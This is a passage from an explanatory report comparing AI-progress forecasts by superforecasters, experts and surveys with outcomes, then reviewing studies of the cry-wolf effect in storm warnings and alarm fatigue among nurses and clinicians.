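| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The experts were less surprised than the superforecasters, but not by much on the hardest question, the olympiad result, where the experts' Brier score was 0.84 and the superforecasters' was 0.95.

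If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But all four depended on progress in language models, so anyone who underestimated those models in 2022 was likely to be wrong about all four, which makes the table better evidence of one large error than of four separate ones.

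The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the experts' was $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

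Individual forecasters in neither group beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still did not outperform the trend formula.

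The institute had also hoped to learn whose views on long-run risk deserve the most trust, but it found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. The results therefore favour neither those who fear a catastrophe by 2100 nor those who think it very unlikely. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

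### The AI Digest survey

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, on where AI would stand at the end of the year. They had mostly come through its newsletter and social media posts, and they expected more from AI than most people do. Half thought that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI published the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

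| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benchmarks** | | | |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is an expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
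| **OpenAI's risk levels** | | | |
| Cyber security rises to medium | Low | 60% | Yes |
| Biological, chemical and nuclear risk rises to high | Medium | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy rises to medium | Low | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion rises to high | Medium | 40% | Category removed |
| **Wider effects** | | | |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
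| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good on the whole, though slightly less accurate than they look. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%, but respondents erred in opposite directions depending on when they answered. OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24%, while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* noted that this score was already higher than earlier respondents had expected for the end of 2025. People who answered after the announcement gave forecasts that were somewhat too high.

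The largest benchmark error was on Cybench, where respondents underestimated AI scores. Some thought the tasks sounded hard and did not extrapolate from earlier scores. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because evidence of hacking ability would bring scrutiny. Their forecasts were about what companies would disclose as much as what their models could do. Britain's NCSC also underestimated AI's hacking ability, so the mistake was not limited to amateurs.

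The median forecasts for the three risk levels that could be settled have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% for each. The 30% forecast for biological and related risks accounts for most of the error. Epoch AI attributed that forecast mainly to respondents' doubts that AI could meaningfully help non-experts create such a threat, and concluded that the respondents had been wrong. That conclusion is too harsh, because OpenAI moved to "High" only as a precaution, so the respondents may have been right about the capability even though they misjudged OpenAI's decision.

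The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date. Revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many respondents expected it to double or triple in a year. Tripling would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue grew to about 4.8 times the 2024 figure.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. Across the seven numerical questions, about 77% of the ranges contained it, which is close to perfect calibration. The share was 87% for SWE-bench Verified but only 58% for revenue, so respondents were overconfident on the question they understood least. Only slightly more than a third of the forecasts included a usable range.

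### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI scientists when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high school history essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander graded their median dates and found six too early and six too late. Only one milestone fell outside the experts' 90% interval. They had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then, and it had not.

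Grace repeated the survey in 2022 with the same wording and mostly different people. This time AI reached nine milestones earlier than the median forecast and none on time or late. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening that early. Some had already happened before the survey. For example, an AI had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but respondents expected this in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five more milestones that respondents had expected to take four to ten years.

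AI researchers are unlikely to have become so much worse at forecasting in six years, and Alexander suspected that the first group had been lucky. People without a clear view may give a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, whatever the date. Someone who always says "six years" will predict 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. If the event happens in 2023, the first answer is off by one year and the second by five, although the same habit produced both. Between the two surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later. That is half the shift expected if respondents had always given the same number of years, whereas the date would not have moved if they had kept to their earlier predictions.

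The wording of the 2016 questions also had a large effect on the answers. Grace asked when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2061. When she asked about every *occupation*, it was 2138. The 77-year gap suggests that respondents did not have a settled view.

A later survey seems to have been off by even more. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved such a problem the month before, though nobody had yet formally validated the result.

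### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a standing panel in the summer of 2025. Its members include computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public (Murphy and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Those with low forecasts argued that such problems are rarely solved and need new concepts, according to the panel's *Wave 2* (2025).

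If the September solution holds up, it would support rather than refute a 60% forecast for 2040, which would get a Brier score of 0.16. The error is clearer in forecasts with nearer dates. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which would score 0.86.

Todd compared several of the panel's other forecasts with the results up to October 2026. The table uses his own figures for the first two measures because he was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel. The time horizon forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

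| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts); 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most of the panel) | 5.7% |
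| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The time horizon result came in before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the forecast period left. One more doubling would take the time horizon past six hours.

In June 2026 Epoch AI fixed errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), so the 94% score is not from quite the same test that panellists had in mind. The conclusion still holds because the best score on the old version had already reached 40% at the end of 2025, a year before the forecast was due.

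Todd gave two reasons for his low forecasts. He had assumed a rate of progress halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and he had thought about scores in points rather than multiples. A score of 2% that gains two points a year reaches 10% after four years, while one that doubles every year reaches 32%. No score can keep doubling as it nears 100%, but thinking in multiples gives better forecasts on a new and difficult test.

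Medians also hide wide disagreement. The superforecasters' median forecast for AI's score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030 was low, but a quarter of them expected at least 60%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Some of the panel's questions are also easy to misread. The institute corrected its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers pointed out that one question was about what panellists would later say about AI progress rather than the progress itself.

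### Does the pattern hold?

These results suggest that AI passes tests sooner than panels expect, while effects that depend on people, laboratories or institutions are harder to predict and sometimes come later than expected. Most of the evidence comes from the same few years of rapid progress, but *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) covers an earlier period. It analysed 69 resolved questions from a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, most of which came due before ChatGPT's release or soon after it. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, but that could have been chance.

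When Prieto pooled all the questions, the bias disappeared because the errors cancelled out. The same could happen in much larger samples. *The knowability of the future* reports that the odds in about a million prediction-market contracts, across twelve subjects, closely matched how often the events happened, but that overall match could still hide a consistent error about AI benchmarks.

Prieto's study supports the claim about tests better than the claim about wider effects. It measured computing power partly by a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. Another measure, the number of papers in a six-month period, may depend on conference deadlines. Prieto doubted that either measure had much to do with AI progress.

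Some forecasts overestimated progress even on tests. The AI Digest respondents and *AI 2027* both predicted higher scores on SWE-bench Verified than models achieved. Both forecasts came from people who already believed that AI would advance quickly, so the bias towards late dates seems limited to typical experts and superforecasters. Todd found that AI company leaders were the main group to expect advances too early, and only slightly. Advances they expected in six months tended to take six to 18.

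Forecasts of AI's wider effects have erred in both directions. Forecasters overestimated public concern about AI and, in the Active Site trial, how many novices would succeed in the laboratory. Most of Todd's fellow forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, but they underestimated how much work people would do with AI's help. Almost everyone underestimated revenue. Even *AI 2027*, which predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures, projected that its leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

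Revenue may be an exception because selling a model requires few other changes. A company can sell the same model to millions of customers at once, and each can start using it the same day. Training a novice in laboratory work or reorganising a hospital takes much longer. Revenue also measures what customers pay rather than what they achieve. If this explanation is right, a dangerous capability could reach many users faster than panels expect, but the harm those users can do would still depend on their skill and resources.

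### Why lists of failed predictions give no failure rate

Lists of famous mistaken AI predictions are easier to find than panels of forecasters whose predictions have been scored. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 44 predictions by 30 people, from 1950 to 2025. All but two were too optimistic about the speed of progress. Six are Elon Musk's, and some of the 44 overlap with or revise earlier predictions by the same person.

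Keenable's list contains only failed predictions, so it can't give a failure rate without a count of the predictions that came true. The 44 failures would be half of the total if the same people made 88 checkable predictions, but only one in 20 if they made 880. Keenable acknowledges that the list is not a census, but a reader who sees 44 failures in a row may easily forget that.

A list of predictions chosen for their fame can misstate how often forecasters fail, even if it includes the successes. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks "the loudest public predictions" and reports that one of the five settled so far came true. Suppose forecasters make 100 cautious predictions, of which 20 fail, and ten bold ones, of which eight fail. The overall failure rate is 28 out of 110, or 25%, but a list of only the bold ones would give 80%. The Ledger's five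 settled predictions are also a tiny sample. Even if they were selected at random, one success would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 72%.

Keenable's rules also make its list more likely to include forecasts that were too early than forecasts that were too late, because a prediction qualifies only once its deadline has passed. A forecast that AI would do something by 2025 could join the list in 2026. The researchers who in effect predicted 2054 for a major mathematics problem may have been almost three decades too late, but their forecast could not join the list until 2054.

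## Do false alarms make the public ignore later warnings?

False alarms can weaken the public's response to later warnings, but studies of real storms have produced conflicting evidence on whether the effect is large enough to matter. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect and have studied it mostly in American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. People still listen to these warnings, so a few false alarms are not enough to make the public ignore them.

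### Fear after a cancelled threat

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz did the founding laboratory work and described it in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He led volunteers to expect something unpleasant, such as an electric shock, then cancelled it and threatened them again. They feared the second threat less, which Breznitz called the false alarm effect. Other experiments varied the pacing of the warnings, the probability of the threat, and whether volunteers could protect themselves. One set tested whether explaining the false alarm could restore credibility.

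People may still act on a warning that no longer frightens them, though. Someone who has sat through ten tornado warnings may calmly go to the basement at the eleventh. The experimenter also controlled the threat, so cancelling it gave volunteers a reason to doubt that he meant to carry it out, whereas a hurricane's change of course is no reason to doubt the forecaster's sincerity.

### Tornado studies that found an effect

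In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of tornado warnings were false alarms. Where that share was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between an area and the average), a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. These estimates allow for the tornadoes' strength and frequency and for the length of advance warning.

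These are large effects, but the study includes no direct observations of how people responded to warnings. Areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, such as weaker houses or storms that are harder to see coming. A statistical model can adjust only for differences that have been measured.

Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, used a large regional survey to look for the missing psychological link between false alarms and ignored warnings. People who thought their warning system was inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would protect themselves in a hypothetical warning. When the researchers compared the answers with official records, an area's actual history of errors partly explained who thought the system was inaccurate. These findings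 fit the cry-wolf effect, but the survey measured how people said they would respond to a warning, not how they actually responded.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 households between 2008 and 2010 to ask what people had done in 17 severe weather events. They generally called within a month of the event. Residents of counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. By the study's coefficients, a ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with 18% lower odds of taking any protective action and 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing. If people were otherwise equally likely to shelter or do nothing, 39% lower odds would reduce the share sheltering from 50% to 38%.

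The result is less reliable than one might expect from the number of interviews. Everyone in a county had the same ratio, so the study could compare at most 17 different values. Only 11% of the sampled households responded, and women and older people were overrepresented. The ratio also included the year of the event, and the analysis left out the tornado's strength. If a violent tornado struck, it would have lowered the county's ratio and given people an obvious reason to shelter, which could produce some of the correlation without any loss of trust. Trainor and colleagues themselves urged significant caution.

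### Studies that found little or no effect

In the summer of 1996, South Carolina's governor ordered almost identical coastal evacuations for hurricanes Bertha and Fran. Both storms made landfall in North Carolina instead. Less than two weeks after Fran, Kirstin Dow, Susan Cutter and their assistants interviewed 271 residents of Hilton Head and Myrtle Beach outside large shops. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) reported that 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran, so more of them left the second time even though the first evacuation had proved unnecessary.

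However, Fran was the stronger storm, and the figure might have been higher than 60% without the false alarm. The interviews are better evidence because people explained their choices. About three-quarters had made the same choice for both storms. Of the 21% who said they would not leave for another hurricane, only a few blamed the earlier false alarms, and most thought their homes were safe. Four-fifths of this group had stayed for both storms, so they had not switched from leaving to staying that summer.

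The survey results were worse for officials. Only 6% to 8% of people named the governor's office as their most reliable source, compared with 15% to 18% for the Weather Channel, a television station. Among people who said their next evacuation decision would depend on circumstances, fewer than 2% said it would depend on official orders. Dow concluded that officials had lost credibility, but the survey didn't measure attitudes before Bertha, so people may already have felt this way. People who paid little attention to the governor still left when the storm data worried them.

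*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), the largest of these studies, ran four online surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States in 2016 and compared their answers with county records. The average respondent's county had a false alarm ratio of nearly 90%, but respondents put the frequency of false alarms at about 39 on a scale from 0 to 100. The correlation between county ratios and respondents' estimates was very close to zero.

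The actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people reported taking action. The standard errors imply that a ratio ten percentage points higher changed the odds of acting by between −3% and +15% in one pair of surveys, and between −6% and +13% in the other. Both ranges exclude the 18% fall implied by Trainor and colleagues' telephone survey, so the two studies conflict, and low statistical power doesn't explain the null result. However, an increase from 80% to 90% may matter less than one from 40% to 50%, and people in the online surveys were recalling tornadoes that could have been long past.

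Surprisingly, people who perceived more false alarms were slightly more likely to have acted, with about 8% higher odds for every ten points on the scale. People who thought the alerts were more accurate were also more likely to have acted, by 15% to 18% for every ten points, although perceived accuracy was almost unrelated to perceived false alarms. A plausible explanation is that people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms, think better of the alerts and take shelter more often. Each person was surveyed only once, so the results cannot establish whether false alarms made people more or less careful.

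After a false alarm, 58% of respondents said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, but 44% said they would be more critical of it and 55% said they would look for more information first. Respondents mostly felt relief and gratitude, and no more anger than during the warning itself. Lim and colleagues concluded that worries about a complacent public may be "overblown", at least for tornadoes in that region. But they also cite surveys that found the opposite, including one in which Nebraska undergraduates who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter.

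### The road-salting experiment

Unlike a survey, an experiment can settle whether false alarms cause people to ignore later warnings, because the researcher decides who receives the false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn had students manage winter road treatment for a town. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the full design and results.

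On each of 60 simulated nights, participants saw a forecast of the lowest temperature and decided whether to spend $1,000 of a virtual budget on salting the roads. If the roads froze without salt, the penalty was $5,000. The cost-loss ratio, which is the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent, was therefore 20%. Salting was the better choice whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%, because the expected penalty was then more than $1,000. Participants could win a few real dollars by managing the budget well.

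A computerised aid also advised most participants whether to salt the roads. LeClerc varied how likely freezing had to be before the aid recommended salting, which changed the number of false alarms. The roads froze on 18 nights in every version, so the number of freezes the aid missed can be calculated from his counts.

| Aid advised salting from | Nights it advised salt | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Freezes missed |
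|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of freezing | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 |

Half of the advised groups also saw the probability of freezing. A control group saw only the temperature forecast. LeClerc excluded students who had salted every night or seemed not to take the task seriously, which left 354 of the 388.

He measured trust on a six-point scale and compliance by comparing participants' decisions with the control group's. A compliance score of 1.00 means the advice made no difference, and 1.10 means participants made the advised choice 10% more often. Cost is the average expected cost of a participant's decisions, regardless of the weather that followed. In each pair of figures, the first is for advice alone and the second is for advice with a probability.

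| Aid advised salting from | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance | Expected cost per night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.29 / 2.38 | 1.05 / 1.06 | $1,084 / $1,028 |
| 20% | 2.42 / 2.83 | 1.11 / 1.20 | $1,050 / $991 |
| 30% | 2.69 / 2.77 | 1.10 / 1.23 | $1,033 / $994 |
| 40% | 2.57 / 2.94 | 0.99 / 1.00 | $1,042 / $997 |
| No advice | 2.37 | – | $1,084 |

The aid at the top of the table, which advised salt almost every night, had a cry-wolf effect. People who used it trusted the forecasts less and followed the advice less than those whose aid used the 20% threshold. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* describes the effect as moderate. Some of the disobedience was sensible, since salting at a 12% chance of freezing wastes money. But participants would have done better by following even this overcautious aid every night, at an expected cost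 of about $963, than they did by choosing when to follow it. When the aid gave no probability, they did no better than people who had no advice.

Reducing false alarms did not steadily improve results, because an aid that warns less often misses more freezes. At the 40% threshold, it missed 11 of 18 freezes and its advice had no effect on decisions. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30%, a small change that a weather service might consider, made no significant difference to trust, compliance or cost when people had only the advice.

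Adding the probability worked better. At the 20% threshold, it raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the expected cost by $59 a night. That closed nearly half the gap between what people paid without it and the $920 they would have paid by following the advice exactly. Trust also rose, although a difference that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. A stated probability prepares people for false alarms, because wet roads after a forecast of "30% chance of freezing" don't show that the forecaster made a mistake.

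The experiment compared only ratios between 53% and 68%, so it can't show what happens at 10% or 95%. Its participants were students who risked a few dollars. In an earlier version of the task, LeClerc found that people who first saw a run of poor forecasts did not regain trust when the forecasts improved, which suggests that the timing of errors matters as well as their number.

### Why the studies disagree

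The studies measured different outcomes, including fear, trust, intentions, remembered behaviour and deaths, which need not change together. The hurricane survey, for example, suggests that people can doubt officials and still evacuate. The tornado studies also differ in whether they used the official false alarm ratio or people's impressions of it. Trainor and colleagues found that 65% of their respondents rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, although the official ratio was above 50% in most of those areas. In their study, the official ratio predicted behaviour and respondents' impressions did not, whereas Lim and colleagues found the reverse. False alarms that people don't notice are unlikely to have made them distrustful, so the telephone survey's result needs another explanation, such as an unconscious habit or a difference between counties that the study did not measure.

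One cause of the gap is that the public and the weather service count different events as false alarms. The service records a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned period. When telephone respondents were asked to define the term, 41% described an event that forecasters had reason to expect but that did not happen as predicted. Another 35% described a warning issued without good reason, and a few mentioned lies. About 7% thought of a siren test or an equipment fault.

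People may therefore remember a near miss as a hit even though the records count it as a false alarm. Hurricanes Bertha and Fran, for example, struck the next state but still caused wind damage in South Carolina. A correct warning can also seem false to a resident who sees no sign of a tornado that hit the far side of the county. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) describes a storm in which a buoy recorded a wave of about ten metres. The storm was plainly extreme, but flooding and damage also depend on the tide and the shape of the coast, so people in one bay can think the warning was exaggerated while those in the next are clearing up.

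The burden of responding matters too. Going to a basement takes a few minutes, but evacuating an island can mean lost wages, hotel bills and hours in traffic. Hilton Head has one road out, and confusion during the Bertha evacuation caused a large jam there. People who remember an evacuation like that may stay home next time even if they believe the forecast. If leaving costs a family $900 and would save it $3,000 in a direct hit, leaving makes financial sense only when a hit is at least 30% likely. For a family that could leave for $300, the threshold is 10%. If the first family stays home when the chance of a hit is 20%, a survey may record the decision as complacency even though it made financial sense.

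People also respond to the reason for a false alarm, if they are told it. *False alarms and near misses*, a 2023 briefing from the UCL Warning Research Centre, advises that openness from agencies can reduce scepticism about both the message and its source. Trainor and colleagues pointed out that the US weather service has no routine way to tell the public that a warning was a false alarm, or why. False alarms caused by mechanical faults may be especially damaging because people can see no storm that would explain them. In Carnation, Washington, where an evacuation siren had repeatedly sounded by mistake, one resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, though she knew this was probably the wrong decision. Her account is only an anecdote, but it describes the cry-wolf effect more directly than most of the statistics do.

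### Rare warnings about a new technology

Some of this probably applies to warnings about AI. If people with sirens in their own towns don't know the local false alarm ratio, few will know the ratio for AI companies, so even an accurate ratio is a poor guide to what the public believes about those companies. Near misses should matter too, because many AI warnings have come partly true, and people who can see that the capability has improved may judge a missed date less harshly than a strict scorer would.

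Tolerance of false tornado warnings is less likely to carry over to AI warnings. People in Alabama know that tornadoes exist, so a false alarm raises doubts only about the time and place. When the danger is new, a false alarm can also raise doubts about whether it exists and whether the warner understands it. A reasonable listener can therefore lose much more trust in an unfamiliar forecaster than in an established one after the same mistake. Suppose a good warner is right 60% of the time and a poor one 10%. A listener who is 95% sure that a weather service is good will give its next warning a 57.5% chance of coming true, and one false alarm lowers this to about 55%. A listener who gives an unfamiliar AI forecaster only a 50% chance of being good will give its next warning a 35% chance, and one false alarm lowers this to about 25%.

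The other main difference is that people get less feedback on AI warnings. LeClerc's participants learned the result of 60 decisions within one session, and counties in the south-eastern surveys had about 13 tornado warnings each in five years. AI warnings take years to resolve and concern different capabilities, and people often disagree about whether the predicted event happened. So they can't learn from experience how often the events a given forecaster calls "likely" happen. Climate projections have the same problem, but stating the uncertainty still seems to increase trust slightly. Among 784 readers of a weather blog, those who saw a range around a projected temperature rise gave it an average trust rating of 3.82 out of 6, compared with 3.62 for those who saw a single figure.

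A stated probability can even do harm when the event is rare and severe. In another version of the salting task, LeClerc gave 286 participants one night on which the temperature might fall to 0°F (about −18°C), far below the usual range. Special salt cost $2,000 and prevented a $12,000 loss, so it was worth buying if the chance of 0°F was about 17% or higher. The table shows the share of participants who bought it.

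| Chance of extreme cold | Temperature forecast only | With the probability | With odds relative to a typical winter night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 15% | 41% |
| 17% | 38% | 17% | 65% |
| 24% | 74% | 18% | 91% |
| 31% | 83% | 29% | 91% |

At a 24% chance, people who knew the probability were about a quarter as likely to take a worthwhile precaution as those who saw only a temperature. They presumably read 24% as "it probably won't happen", which was true but not a good reason to do nothing. Telling people that the odds were 9.5 times higher than usual persuaded nearly everyone to take the precaution, but the same format also led 41% to buy the salt when the chance was too low to justify it. LeClerc could calculate those relative odds from about a century of weather records. No such records exist for a capability that AI has never had, so AI forecasters need some other comparison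 to help people interpret a small probability.

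## When do people who work with alarms stop responding to them?

People who work with alarms often respond to them more slowly, or ignore more of them, when most need no action. Researchers call this alarm fatigue. It resembles the cry-wolf effect among the public, but the alarms are far more frequent. The counties in the tornado surveys had only a few warnings a year, whereas a single intensive care bed can produce nearly eight audible alarms an hour. The people who hear them are also trained, have other urgent work, and often find out within minutes whether an alarm was real. Their doubts are therefore better informed than the public's, and ignoring an alarm can be a sensible use of their time.

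### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance with an alarm as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance on it as the tendency to do nothing as long as there is no alert. A driver who brakes at every collision alert shows high compliance, while one who looks away from the road because no alert has sounded shows high reliance. Ideally, false alarms would reduce only compliance and missed events would reduce only reliance.

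*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether people behave this way. In the experiment, 32 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. Three of the four groups had a spoken alert, and people with an imperfect alert knew which kind of error to expect.

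| Type of alert | Failures it caught | False alarms | Average response time when it caught a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.91 seconds (no alert) |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 1.69 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 0.37 seconds |

False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. Students whose alert gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a real alarm as those with a perfect alert, and longer than those with no alert. They still responded to 93% of real alarms, so they were probably checking the gauge first rather than ignoring the alert. They also tracked the target poorly while the alert was silent, which suggests they kept looking at the gauge even though this alert never missed a failure. Missed failures reduced only reliance. Students with the miss-prone alert watched the gauge more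 closely, but responded at once when the alert sounded.

Dixon and colleagues suggested that false alarms are easier to notice than misses, so people may conclude that the whole system is unreliable. Their groups had only about eight students each, and the difference in tracking between the two imperfect alerts was not statistically significant. The result also doesn't mean designers should prefer misses, because a missed failure had little consequence for these students but could kill someone in a hospital.

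### Matching responses to reliability

*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports an experiment in which 138 students did a demanding task while alarms went off that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so when a quarter of the alarms were true, they responded to roughly a quarter of all the alarms. The rest took an all-or-nothing approach.

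This habit, called probability matching, is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell which alarms are more likely to be real. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are real, a response costs $100, and ignoring a real alarm costs $1,000. Responding to every alarm costs $10,000. Responding to a random quarter of them costs $2,500 but misses about 19 real alarms, which brings the total to about $21,250. If ignoring a real alarm costs only $200, the best choice is to ignore them all, which costs $5,000, while matching costs $6,250. Matching makes more sense when people can pick out the alarms that are more likely to be real, as experienced staff often can.

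### Alarms in hospitals

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. Nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. Even among 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to warrant treatment.

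Bonafide and colleagues (2015) studied how staff respond to alarms, which these counts don't measure. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, they filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital. Only 12.9% of the alarms about patients' conditions called for action in intensive care, and 1.0% did on a general ward. The researchers measured how long nurses outside the room took to check on a potentially critical alarm. The table gives the nurses' modelled response times, in minutes, by the number of alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours that had needed no action.

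| Earlier alarms needing no action | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 | 15.6 |

The raw figures for the ward show that after 80 or more such alarms, nurses checked half of the new alarms within 8.3 minutes, slightly sooner than the 9.8 minutes after fewer than 30. But the slowest quarter of checks took more than 57 minutes, compared with about 18 after fewer than 30 alarms. The average therefore obscures these very long delays, which are presumably the most dangerous.

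The study was too small to adjust for workload or how ill the patients were, so it can't show that the earlier alarms caused the delays. A nurse who has just found a healthy baby with a loose sensor has a good reason not to hurry back. At the time, *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* found only one other study that linked the number of alarms to response time. Nurses in that study took 57.6 seconds to respond to the patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds for those with the fewest. However, their exposure to false alarms made no measurable difference, so the number of alarms may matter as much as their accuracy.

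Nurses also respond faster to more serious alarms. In a larger study by Bonafide's team, they took 1.2 minutes to respond to an alarm for a lethal heart rhythm and 10.4 minutes for other alarms, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. Response times rose by 15% with each hour of a shift, which suggests that ordinary tiredness explains some of what people call alarm fatigue.

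### Repeated reminders

Doctors face a similar problem with electronic records, which remind them about vaccines and tests and warn them about drug interactions. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts sent to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York. The typical clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

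Each additional reminder per patient visit was associated with a 30% fall in the acceptance rate. For example, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders at three per visit would accept 14% at four and about 10% at five. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats about the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

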